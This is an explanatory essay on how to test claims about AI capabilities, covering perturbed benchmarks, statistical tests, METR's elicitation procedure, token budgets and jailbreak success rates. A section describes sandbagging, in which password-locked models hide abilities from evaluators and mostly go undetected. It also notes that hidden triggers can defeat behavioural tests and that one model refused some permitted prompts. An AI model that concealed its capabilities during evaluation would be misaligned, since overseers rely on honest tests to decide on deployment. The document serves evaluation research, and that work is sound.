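Altering existing problems takes less work than writing over a thousand new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and set conditions such as requiring a whole-number answer. They filled in each template 50 times and gave the resulting 5,000 questions to 25 models. Of these, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the variants. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that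 the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and aren't capable of genuine logical reasoning.

Part of the paper's evidence for fragility is how much scores varied across 50 sets of 100 questions. Gemma2-9B did over 12% better on its best set than on its worst. Chance alone could produce a gap that large. A model with a steady 80% chance of answering each question correctly would show a gap of about 18 percentage points between the best and worst of 50 such sets.

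The average drop is better evidence, but Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found two problems with it when they retested 20 of the models. One is that the 50 variants of a question are not 50 independent results, because a hard question has hard variants. They therefore fitted this model of the chance p that an answer is right:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a<sub>i</sub> + b·V + c·γ

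Here a<sub>i</sub> is a baseline for template i, and V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original. γ measures the size of the numbers in the question as the sum of their base-10 logarithms, so a question containing 10 and 1,000 has a γ of 4. If changing the question hurts performance by itself, b should be reliably negative. Without the γ term, the effect was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models.

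The variants also contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. When Długosz and colleagues added the γ term to account for number size, the effect of the variants was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Harder arithmetic therefore probably caused some of the drop. Zhang and colleagues had removed this confound from GSM1k by matching the sizes of the answers. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it could write a program to do the calculation. After the retest, memorised patterns remained the likely explanation for only two models.

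The retest undermines the general conclusion that language models can't reason, but it doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. With only 100 original questions, a real drop of two or three points would be hard to detect. The retest also covers only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, all of them now old.

Mirzadeh and colleagues got much larger drops by adding a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one question, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. Two models subtracted the five and answered 185 instead of 190. One small model's accuracy fell by over 65% on such questions. These results refute a claim that the model ignores irrelevant details. They are weaker evidence that it can't reason, because school problems seldom include useless numbers and some pupils would probably subtract the five too. A tester should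 give the altered questions to people before deciding that the difficulty hasn't changed.

Frontier models still fail some changes of this kind in 2026, but they don't all fail the same ones. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tests whether models can predict the result of running a short program. GPT-5.2 was right 99.12% of the time on the original inputs, but its accuracy fell by 19.52 points when the researchers changed the inputs. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 99.10% to 99.36%. Since Gemini's accuracy didn't fall, the new inputs can't have been much harder in general, so GPT-5.2's drop needs another explanation.

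The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) puts problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, through 13 transformations that distort or re-encode the text. On average, GPT-5.4's score fell by only 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. But with one distortion, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran horizontally and 65% when the same text ran vertically, a weakness its average doesn't show. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52%, but it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Those refusals would matter to somebody who needs the answers, but they are not evidence that Claude can't do the mathematics.

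Ordinary typing errors can also lower scores. According to *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard slips lowered GPT-5.4's score by an average of 14.7 points in its "thinking" mode, the largest drop among the frontier systems tested. The researchers conclude that reasoning makes a model more fragile, but samples of 100 questions are limited evidence for such a general claim. Typing errors are a fair test only if they leave the question's meaning unchanged, because a slip that turns 15 into 16 changes the right answer.

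GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both predate GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Nobody should assume that the newer models share these faults, or that they don't.

### How many answers changed by chance

Suppose a model attempts 200 problems in their original form and then in a changed form of equal difficulty. It solves 180 of the originals and 160 of the changed versions.

| | Changed form right | Changed form wrong |
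|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 152 | 28 |
| **Original wrong** | 8 | 12 |

The 164 problems with the same result in both forms reveal nothing about the direction of the effect, so a paired test looks only at the other 36. If the change made no difference, each of those would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 28 to 8 would then occur about 0.12% of the time. The usual approximation is McNemar's test:

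χ² = (28 − 8)² / (28 + 8) = 11.1

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The estimated drop is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 16.

So the model probably did do worse on the changed problems, but the tester can't yet report that the change broke 28 of them. Most models choose their words partly at random, so some answers would flip even if nobody changed anything. To find out how many, the tester runs the original problems a second time. These are three results the tester might get:

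| Second run of the originals | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | What it suggests about the changed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 1 | 1 | Nearly all 36 flips come from the change, which helped on some problems and hurt on others |
| Noisy model | 8 | 8 | About 8 of the 28 losses are chance, and the change accounts for about 20 |
| Lucky first run | 22 | 8 | The model solves only 166 originals this time, so most of the drop would have happened anyway |

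With the steady model, the tester should look at the eight problems that became solvable, since the change may have made them easier. The last result weakens the tester's case most. The coin-toss calculation assumes that the first run was typical. If somebody picked the 180 as the best of several attempts, a second run will usually be worse, whatever the tester does to the problems.

A second run shows how many answers flip by chance, but not which ones. To attribute a particular failure to the change, the tester needs to run that problem repeatedly in both its original and changed forms. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), which tests GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and six other models as scientific agents, has a reasonable design for this. The researchers run each condition three times from the start and use the same prompts, tools and settings for the clean and disturbed versions.

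Some evaluators, including Mirzadeh and colleagues, keep answers from changing by chance by setting the model to always choose its most probable next word. A second run of the same text then gives nearly the same answers, but this can hide how close the model was to answering differently. The tester can therefore compare the effect of the change being tested with the effect of a trivial one. GSM-Symbolic provides this comparison with versions in which only the names are changed, and for most models the original score was close to the middle of the scores on those versions.

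### Rules that reverse the familiar answer

A model that partly remembers a problem's solution may still solve an ordinary variant of it. The tester can prevent this by changing the problem so that the remembered solution is wrong. In the Monty Hall puzzle, for example, a player picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and switching doors improves the player's odds. If the doors are glass and the player has picked the one with the car, switching is a mistake. A model that still recommends switching has matched the problem to the familiar puzzle and failed to account for the change.

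In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) changed the images in 40 multiple-choice medical questions. They replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option the right answer, and left the text unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%.

Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had learned to pair particular images with particular answers, but acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read. An evaluator can distinguish between these explanations by checking which wrong answers GPT-5 chose, not just how many. If it mostly chose the answer that had been right for the old image, it was probably recalling that answer. If its mistakes were spread across the other options, the new images were probably just harder to read.

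*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* also tests models on inputs that make a program stop with an error instead of returning a value. Gemini 3 Pro, which was almost perfect on ordinary inputs, recognised that an error would occur in only 50.72% of these cases. This seems to limit the claim that Gemini can work out what a program does. Before concluding that the claim is broken, a tester should check that the instructions allowed "it fails" as an answer.

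### Missing information

If a model can answer questions about an image without seeing it, its score on those questions is not evidence that it can read images. Gu and colleagues tested six models on questions associated with two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA, with and without the images. Without the images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.89% to 67.56% on the NEJM questions, but only from 86.59% to 82.91% on the JAMA questions.

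A doctor can sometimes make a diagnosis from the written case alone, so those figures don't prove that GPT-5 cheated or memorised anything. The researchers therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.28% with the images and 37.71% without them, while guessing would give 20%. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer, as it should have.

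The score from the blind run can serve as the null score in the adjustment for null agents. GPT-5's adjusted score is then (66.28 − 37.71) / (100 − 37.71), or about 46%. The images helped GPT-5, so the claim that it can use them survives, but the claim that it answers two-thirds of such questions by reading the image fails.

To see where the blind answers came from, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. When they replaced all four, GPT-5's blind score fell to 20%. The model had apparently relied on the familiar set of options, which it could have memorised because many of the questions are online.

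Another of their tests shows why a repeat run matters. When they shuffled the answer options, GPT-5 got 10 fewer questions right without the images and 8 more right with them. They interpret the fall as a sign of shortcuts and the rise as probably chance, although the two changes are nearly the same size. The other leading models also did worse without the images after the shuffle, which supports that interpretation, but a second run of the unshuffled questions would have been better evidence.

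Newer models have the same weakness. *Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) found that frontier models readily describe images they were not given, including signs of disease. In the most extreme case, a model with no access to images ranked first on a standard chest X-ray question benchmark. Scores fell markedly when the instructions told the models to guess without an image. Testers should therefore remove the images and try both the ordinary prompt and one that tells the model to guess, because the second alone can understate how much of the ordinary score the model gets without using the images.

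*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) attributes this behaviour to the usual training objective, on which a model that ignores the image can do almost as well as one that uses it. Training therefore does little to make a model use the image. Across ten subject areas, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image on 46.1% of questions. This is weak evidence that the models can do without the image, because on a test with four options, at least one of five random guessers would be right 76% of the time. The accuracy gained from the image is more informative, and it ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points depending on the subject. A general claim that a model "understands images" has to hold for subjects at both ends of that range.

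The tester can also make a question impossible to answer by giving it a false premise. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) included such questions among 4,473 tests on four older or smaller models. All four models handled mild and moderate changes fairly well but failed almost every impossible question. Anyone who claims that a model can detect when it lacks the information to answer should expect this test.

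### Searching for the next case

In all of these methods, the tester chooses the changes in advance. A search instead uses each result to choose what to try next, so it can find weaknesses that nobody anticipated.

Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, introduced, looks for tasks that a model passes about half the time. The search starts from simple requests and a stock of additions that make them harder, such as a length limit. It combines a request with up to a few additions, runs the result on the model and estimates the pass rate p. It then scores the case:

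reward = 1 − 2 |p − 0.5|

A case gets a reward of 1 if the model passes it half the time, and 0 if the model always passes or always fails it. The search tends to use more additions after a case that was too easy and fewer after one that was too hard. It also returns more often to requests and additions that have led to high rewards. It stops when the budget runs out or new cases stop appearing.

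The reasoning behind the 50% target comes from item response theory. In the version used here, the chance of passing depends only on the gap between the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty β:

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − β)</sup>)

When the model's ability equals the case's difficulty, its probability of passing, p, is 50%. When ability exceeds difficulty by two units, p is 88%, and for larger gaps p is so close to 100% that a pass is little evidence of how able the model is. Evaluators can locate the limit of the model's ability most precisely with cases where p is near 50%.

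Wang, Yu and Zhang ran the search on nine open models, aiming for 50 cases per model in each of four areas, including writing under constraints and standing by a correct answer when the user disputes it. To check the results, they had all nine models attempt every case 40 times and calculated each case's difficulty from the answers. Most cases were close to the limit of the model the search had targeted, and the search found harder cases for stronger models. The worst miss was on harmful requests, where one small model's cases were much too easy for it, with an average pass rate of 83%.

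This test of the search method used small and medium-sized models, so it doesn't show how frontier models would perform. The cases also depend on which requests and additions were available to the search, and in three of the four areas an AI judge decided what counted as a pass. Still, the method is useful for testing a capability claim. If a developer claims that a model follows complex writing instructions 95% of the time, a search can find how many constraints it takes to lower that rate to 50%. If three constraints are enough and the claim covers requests with five, the claim is false as stated. An attacker looking only for the worst case would reward failure itself, and might find one prompt that always fails without learning how far the weakness extends.

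Searches for failures also pick up flukes, because a prompt that causes a failure once by chance looks the same as one that causes it every time. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tested for this after searching Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and other models for habits that appear in the wrong context, such as unwarranted refusals. It took the top 45 prompts from each search, wrote 20 altered versions of each and sampled 100 responses to every version. Except in the search on mathematics, average failure rates were generally in the tens of percent, so most of these faults were not one-off accidents. These rates apply only to prompts that a search selected.

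### Work with no answer key

All of these tests need a right answer, but some claims are about work that has none. One example is the claim that AI agents can do AI research, since a new research question has no official solution.

To support a claim that AI can do research, developers sometimes get an AI-written paper accepted at a conference. This is a weak test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

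With no answer key to grade against, Kirgis and colleagues had an agent's work judged by people who had already studied the same questions. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not made public, so the agent could not look up the findings. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments, and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

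The authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, but their research judgement was poor. They dismissed promising ideas after testing them on small, artificial datasets, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research.

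To check whether their harness had caused the failure, the researchers repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and got similar results. A lack of time or money also seems an unlikely cause. Although the original authors had taken months, the agents finished with hours to spare and spent less than half of their model budget.

Bias is harder to rule out. The authors knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. A good control would give human researchers the same question and six days, and have the authors grade both papers without knowing which was which. If the human paper also scored 1 or 2, the test would have been too hard to tell capable researchers from incapable ones.

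Two rejections are enough to refute a claim that these agents reliably produce publishable research in a week. They don't rule out occasional success, since an agent that succeeds half the time would fail twice in a row one time in four. They also don't contradict the study's evidence that agents can do the engineering part of the work.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematics is unusual among open-ended fields because a computer can sometimes check a result even when nobody knew the answer beforehand. In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of AI-produced mathematical manuscripts. When one of these manuscripts includes a machine-checked proof, a critic can skip much of the usual work and concentrate on what the machine did not check.

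In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language. A small core program checks that every step follows from the definitions and the accepted axioms. If every step passes and the core has no bug, the formal theorem is proved, whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, so an evaluator doesn't need to look for gaps in the argument.

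The critic should check whether the formal theorem matches the manuscript's claim. In Lean's standard natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 because there are no negative numbers. An author who forgets this may prove a statement that looks like the intended theorem but means something else. A worse case is a theorem whose assumptions contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction and the proof is valid but worthless. To find such faults, the critic can ask for an example that satisfies all the assumptions, or have a specialist write the formal statement without seeing the manuscript's version. The critic should also run the proof on a clean machine and list the axioms it uses, because an author can add axioms in Lean or leave a step unproved behind a placeholder.

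A manuscript without a formal proof needs ordinary expert review, since a polished argument can hide an error whether a language model or a person wrote it. Even a correct and faithful proof may not be new, so somebody has to search the literature. Unpublished work could also have reached the model, as in the enzyme dispute.

The claim about the model's capability needs separate evidence. A set of correct proofs shows that the model, with whatever help it had, can produce some correct proofs. Its success rate depends on how many problems it attempted. A hundred proofs from two hundred attempts would support a very different claim from a hundred proofs from a million attempts. The critic therefore needs a record of every attempt, as for any other score.

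A new test could use the method of Kirgis and colleagues. Mathematicians who have proved a theorem but not yet published it would give the model a formal statement of it, and a proof assistant would check the model's proof. The problems would be new and known to be solvable, and opinions about AI would not affect the grading.

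## Testing claims that a system cannot do something

No single result can show that a model is unable to solve a problem, though one machine-checked proof is enough to show that it solved one. Developers mostly make claims of inability about dangerous tasks, such as helping a novice build a weapon or breaking into a well-defended network, and a decision to release the model may depend on these claims.

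A low score is consistent with a claim that a system cannot do something, so an evaluator who wants to break the claim has to try to raise the score. Careless work, such as using broken tools or setting a short time limit, hurts a developer who claims that a model can repair software but helps one who claims that a model can't break into networks. This can happen without cheating if the team stops at the first low score that looks plausible.

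*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a software security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the weaknesses of one kind. When another team ran the same model in a better harness, it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The 5% score was accurate for the first harness but worthless as evidence that the model lacked the ability. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a capability claim that leaves out how the evaluators elicited the performance is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

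### METR's procedure

In its 2024 elicitation guidelines, METR aims to measure what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, not only what it does during the test. METR gives three reasons: somebody might steal the model and train it further, many users will try many prompts, and a developer might have adjusted the model to fail these particular tasks without removing the ability.

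The evaluators split their tasks into a development set, on which they can practise, and a test set, which produces the score. They then work as follows:

1. Train the model to follow instructions and use tools, put it in the best available harness, and pick the version that performs best.
2. Run it on the development tasks, find out why it fails, and fix what they can. They may stop once they have removed every easily fixed failure and have also dealt with either all the major kinds of failure or the five most important ones.
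3. Run it on the test tasks and sort the failures that remain.
4. Look for signs that the process went wrong.
5. Describe why each failed run failed, and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically.

The sorting in the third step matters most for a claim of inability.

| Kind of failure | Example | What happens to it in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a small fix would remove it on nearly any task | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or the harness cuts off the instructions | The evaluators fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success |
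| Real: there is no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | It stays a failure, provided that the evaluators tried to fix such failures on the development tasks |
| Tradeoff: a fix for this task might do harm on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | The evaluators treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development tasks and accept what remains |

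METR identifies a spurious failure by asking whether an attentive person with no specialist knowledge could spot and correct it, and whether the model consistently errs in the same direction. A little training could correct a model that always underestimates how hard a task is, but a model whose estimates are too high on some tasks and too low on others may really be poor at judging difficulty.

The warning signs in the fourth step include low success even on easy tasks, and very different scores for the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. METR is also suspicious if the total drops significantly after the evaluators exclude or repeat runs, since doing so is meant to remove spurious failures.

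When METR wrote the guidelines, it had not run a full evaluation this way or tested whether failures fall into these three kinds. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### How the sorting changes a score

Suppose a developer claims that its model can complete fewer than half of 100 computer intrusion tasks. The model completes 38, and the evaluators read the transcripts of the other 62.

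| Why the run failed | Runs | Kind | Succeeded after a fix and a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refused | 14 | Spurious | 8 |
| The harness crashed or cut off the instructions | 6 | Spurious | 4 |
| The model gave up with most of its budget unspent | 8 | Spurious | 3 |
| The browsing tool misread a page | 10 | Tradeoff | 4 |
| The model reasoned wrongly about a technical point | 24 | Real | Not rerun |

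Rerunning the spurious failures raises the score to 53%, and rerunning the tradeoffs as well raises it to 57%. If the evaluators had skipped the reruns and counted all 28 spurious failures as successes, they would have reported 66%. That is too high, because 13 of those runs failed for other reasons when rerun, but it errs on the side of caution. If the developer had claimed only that the model stays under 80%, the evaluators could have done without the reruns.

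With 100 tasks, a score of 57% has a margin of error of about ten points, so it does not quite refute the claim that the model completes fewer than half, but it removes the support that the 38% score seemed to give. A developer who classified refusals and runs where the model gave up early as "real" failures would have kept most of that support, which is why METR wants a third party to be able to check the classification against the transcripts.

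METR also expects evaluators to allow for what the model might do later, with more elicitation or more time. Evaluators could base this margin on how earlier models improved. If outsiders had typically raised those models' scores by 12 points within a year, the developer should prepare safeguards for a model that scores about 69%.

### Whether the budget was large enough

A failed task is scored the same whether the model ran out of budget or lacked the ability. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how much this matters. They ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with a limit of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. On the five benchmarks outside security, the models could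 also submit up to 999 answers, and their software summarised earlier work when a conversation grew too long.

The benefit of a larger token budget varied a lot by benchmark. Raising the budget for FrontierMath from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million increased scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points, on a sample of only 12 problems. On SWE-bench Pro, where evaluators already allow about 16 million tokens, raising the budget to 30 million added 0.3 points.

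For claims about dangerous abilities, the most relevant result comes from 71 security puzzles with a cap of 50 million tokens. To see whether a model had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues calculated how fast its score was still rising at the cap:

growth = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log<sub>10</sub>2

This is how many percentage points the model would gain from a tenfold increase in budget if the trend continued. A model that rose from 40% to 43% over the last doubling has a growth of about 10. The researchers treated anything below 1 as levelling off. All ten models they tested on the puzzles were above 1, so the score at 50 million tokens does not show the limit of what any of them can do.

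On a longer test, a simulated 32-step network attack, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, the oldest (Claude Sonnet 4.5) at a low score and the newest (Claude Mythos Preview) at a high one. Sonnet 4.5's result is better evidence of inability than an ordinary low score, because more tokens had stopped helping.

These results are still evidence about one way of working. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple, general methods and did not tailor the harness to each benchmark, so they describe their results as a lower bound. On the security tasks, the software signalled to the models when they had succeeded. That is probably fair, because a real intruder can usually tell whether an intrusion worked, but a mathematician working on an unsolved problem gets no such signal.

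Newer models usually gained more from large budgets than older ones did. A developer who reuses last year's budget may therefore underestimate this year's model by more than last year's, and wrongly report that it cannot do a task.

### Running out of tasks that models fail

Setting an upper limit also requires tasks that the model fails because it lacks the ability to do them. By early 2026, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), the best models could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks that METR uses to measure time horizons. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, but the newsletter Understanding AI reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Anyone claiming that Opus 4.6 could not do a week's work had almost no evidence for it.

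METR has since drawn on a wider range of evidence. Its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's own infrastructure), company disclosures about their internal use of AI agents, public information about performance in real work, and "noteworthy absences of evidence". The last item presumably assumes that if models could do something valuable, people would be seen using them for it. That inference is reasonable for ordinary commercial work but much weaker for abilities that a user would want to hide.

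### Whether the evaluators tried well enough

METR suggests giving the model to a second team to see whether they can raise the score significantly. If they can, the first team's effort was inadequate, but a failure is harder to interpret because both teams may have had the same ideas. METR doesn't expect evaluators to rule out every possible improvement, since another team that tried 100 strategies might get lucky with one. Evaluators claim only that no known approach would predictably make a large difference.

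Evaluators can also practise on a model they know has the ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to perform like a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. The evaluators run their whole procedure without the password. If the model scores lower than it does with the password, their elicitation missed something. But a naturally hidden ability may be harder to elicit than a password-locked one, and the result depends partly on how well the developers locked the model.

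*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect sandbagging, in which a model conceals its true capabilities. A model might do this on purpose if it recognised a test for dangerous abilities. One team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked. The other three were honest, but two of those had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A second team of the same size had to identify the sandbagging models.

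In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and inspect the models' internal activity, but they couldn't do any training. They classified only one of the five models correctly, while calling every model honest would have got three right. They suspected all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar, which was not honest, was fit to deploy.

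Prompting misled the testers most. They looked for prompts that produced surprisingly large improvements, but honest models also improved, sometimes with irrelevant prompts. Cedar, which had learned to imitate a real weaker model, improved less than some honest models did. A tool that checked the models' internal activity for signs of deception flagged Cedar, but it also gave false alarms, and the testers didn't trust it.

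In the second phase, the testers had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. For each task, they trained a model on a single correct solution written by a stronger model, then tested it again. This always raised Cedar's score above the one it reached with its password. The testers now identified Cedar and cleared one honest model, but they no longer identified Oak, so they were right about two of the five models. Oak held back only on security puzzles that required tools, and the testers ran out of time before training it on those. When the researchers trained it on them after the contest, its score rose by about 35 points.

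Training also produced false alarms. One honest model gained 10 points on science questions, and training raised Oak's score by 35 points, far more than the 13 its password unlocked. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the improvement whether a model was hiding something, but doesn't need to know that to test a claim of inability. If one demonstration raises the score over the agreed limit, the model could do the work with very little help, whatever had held it back.

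This reasoning fails if the demonstration gives away the answer. Most of the models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses because the opponent always played the same way and a model could copy the winning moves. The evaluator should therefore train the model on one task and test it on others that need different solutions. But the tasks can't be too different. Training Oak on other kinds of task did not improve its score on the security puzzles. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this training isn't possible where nobody can write a correct demonstration, as with a kind of attack that people haven't discovered.

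*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the difference between the two phases. A model that hides an ability behind a trigger can defeat any behavioural test that leaves the model unchanged, but training changes the model and may remove the trigger. Adding random noise also changes the model, and the paper cites observations that noise makes a sandbagging model perform better and an honest one perform worse. Taylor and colleagues found noise less useful. With the best amount of noise, scores rose by an average of 9% on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 4% on tasks where they weren't, a difference too small to show that a particular model is sandbagging.

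The experiment had only one team of testers and ten models, including those in an easier practice round, which is too few to estimate a general detection rate for sandbagging. The locked models were also deliberately trained to sandbag, and a model that came to sandbag by itself might be easier or harder to catch.

For real models, METR also relies on help from the developer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that when METR evaluated GPT-5 before release, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations up to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, but three of them had no company involvement. All three were on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

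### When safeguards do the preventing

The claim that a model cannot do something needs a different test from the claim that its safeguards prevent it. A model that refuses every request for help with a weapon may still be able to explain how to build one. To test for inability, evaluators need a version without the refusals, which is why METR counts a refusal as a spurious failure. Testing the safeguards requires the system customers will use, including its refusals and filters, and people who try to get past them.

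If somebody steals a model's weights, the filters on the developer's servers no longer apply and the thief can train the refusals away, but a model that really lacks a capability still lacks it after the theft. A developer who has shown only that the safeguards hold therefore also has to show that the weights are secure.

As with penetration testing, a failed attack is hard to interpret unless the report includes the following:

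| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Access | Testers with an ordinary account learn less than testers who can see the filters' decisions or switch off one safeguard at a time |
| Time | An afternoon without a success is no evidence about an attacker who has a month |
| Skill | A safeguard that stops novices may not stop specialists |
| Number of attempts | A safeguard that fails once in a hundred tries will usually survive ten |
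| Definition of success, and who judged it | An answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless |
| Version and date | The developer can change a filter without changing the model |

The first three resemble the factors that make up attack potential in the Common Criteria.

### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Red teams often summarise their work as an attack success rate. This is usually the share of harmful requests for which at least one counted attempt worked, not the share of all attempts that worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* why two such rates often can't be compared.

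The number of attempts is one reason. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>K</sup>

If a system succeeds in 1% of independent attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 392. Chouldechova and colleagues found that Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival, but had taken the most promising of 392 responses to each request for their own method and a single response for the rival. The rival might have done as well with 392 responses.

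Different judges also give different success rates. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open models. For one method, a judge that only checked for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). An AI judge, which also considered how specific and convincing the answers were, counted 4 (2.7%). The disagreement alone doesn't prove which judge was wrong, but of the 50 responses the researchers read from one model, 31 only restated the request.

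Even the same judge can distort a comparison between two systems. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected rate as:

reported rate = t·α + f·(1 − α)

Here α is the true rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose α is 50% for both systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If t is 90% and f is 30% on one system, the reported rate is 60%. If t is 76% and f is 16% on the other, the reported rate is 46%. One system looks clearly safer, although both are equally safe.

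When a safeguard is strong, false alarms can outnumber real successes. If attackers succeed 1% of the time, a judge that detects 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 5% of failed ones will report a success rate of nearly 6%, and most of the successes it reports will be false. People should therefore check every reported success before a developer or a critic relies on the rate.

The choice of requests also matters. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from a published test and judged that answering only one of them would clearly violate the provider's policy. A high success rate on the other nine is weak evidence about safety.

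Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving each method the same number of responses, validating the judge, and reporting how failures accumulate over repeated attempts. A rate measured that way still depends on the requests used, so a developer shouldn't quote it beside a competitor's figure from a different set.

### Whether testing can show inability at all

Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that evaluations can't set an upper limit on what a model can do. A success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt, tool or training yet, and evaluators have no principled way to know when they have found the best one. A model that has most of the parts of a dangerous skill might also pick up the rest from material a user gives it. Evaluators also can't test for an ability they haven't thought of.

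They are right about the unqualified claim that a model cannot do something. But a developer can make a bounded claim, such as "four specialists who could retrain the model spent six weeks and 50 million tokens per task, and the model completed no more than 12% of the tasks". Another team can refute that claim by doing better with the same resources. It is still hard to base a decision on such a claim, because the public wants to know what the model will do in the world, not what four specialists managed.

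Concluding that a model cannot do something because it failed a test depends on assumptions, which Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that developers should publish and defend. One is that the evaluators considered every relevant way the model could cause harm. Another is that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail the real ones, which is false if there is an easier route to the same harm. A third is that the evaluators' elicitation was good enough.

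For misuse by people, "good enough" fairly clearly means better than the attackers can manage. Evaluators can have an advantage because a developer can let them retrain the model and remove its refusals, while the public gets only monitored access. As with Weissman's penetration teams, their failure is good evidence that amateurs would fail too, but much weaker evidence about a state with its own specialists. The advantage largely disappears if the weights leak or the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart accept that such an argument could work in principle, but in 2024 they thought existing evaluations fell short of it.

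A model that might act on its own could use an ability that no evaluator managed to draw out. Evaluators would therefore need to get close to the model's true limit rather than just outdo an attacker, and Barnett and Thiergart know of no way to justify a claim that evaluators have done so. They propose that regulators halt development when a developer can't justify its assumptions. Applied strictly to autonomous systems today, that rule would stop nearly every developer. People who reject it for that reason can still support the requirement that developers publish their assumptions.

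A bounded claim also becomes less useful for decisions as elicitation improves. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 100% with no change to the model, so a developer who relies on such a claim should set a date to repeat the test.

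## Checking a reported failure before it counts

An evaluator who is rewarded for disproving capability claims has the opposite bias from the developer and is inclined to accept failures too readily. GPT-4 Turbo's first score of 5%, for example, came from a weak harness, and a tester who hoped to show that the model was incapable would have had little reason to question it.

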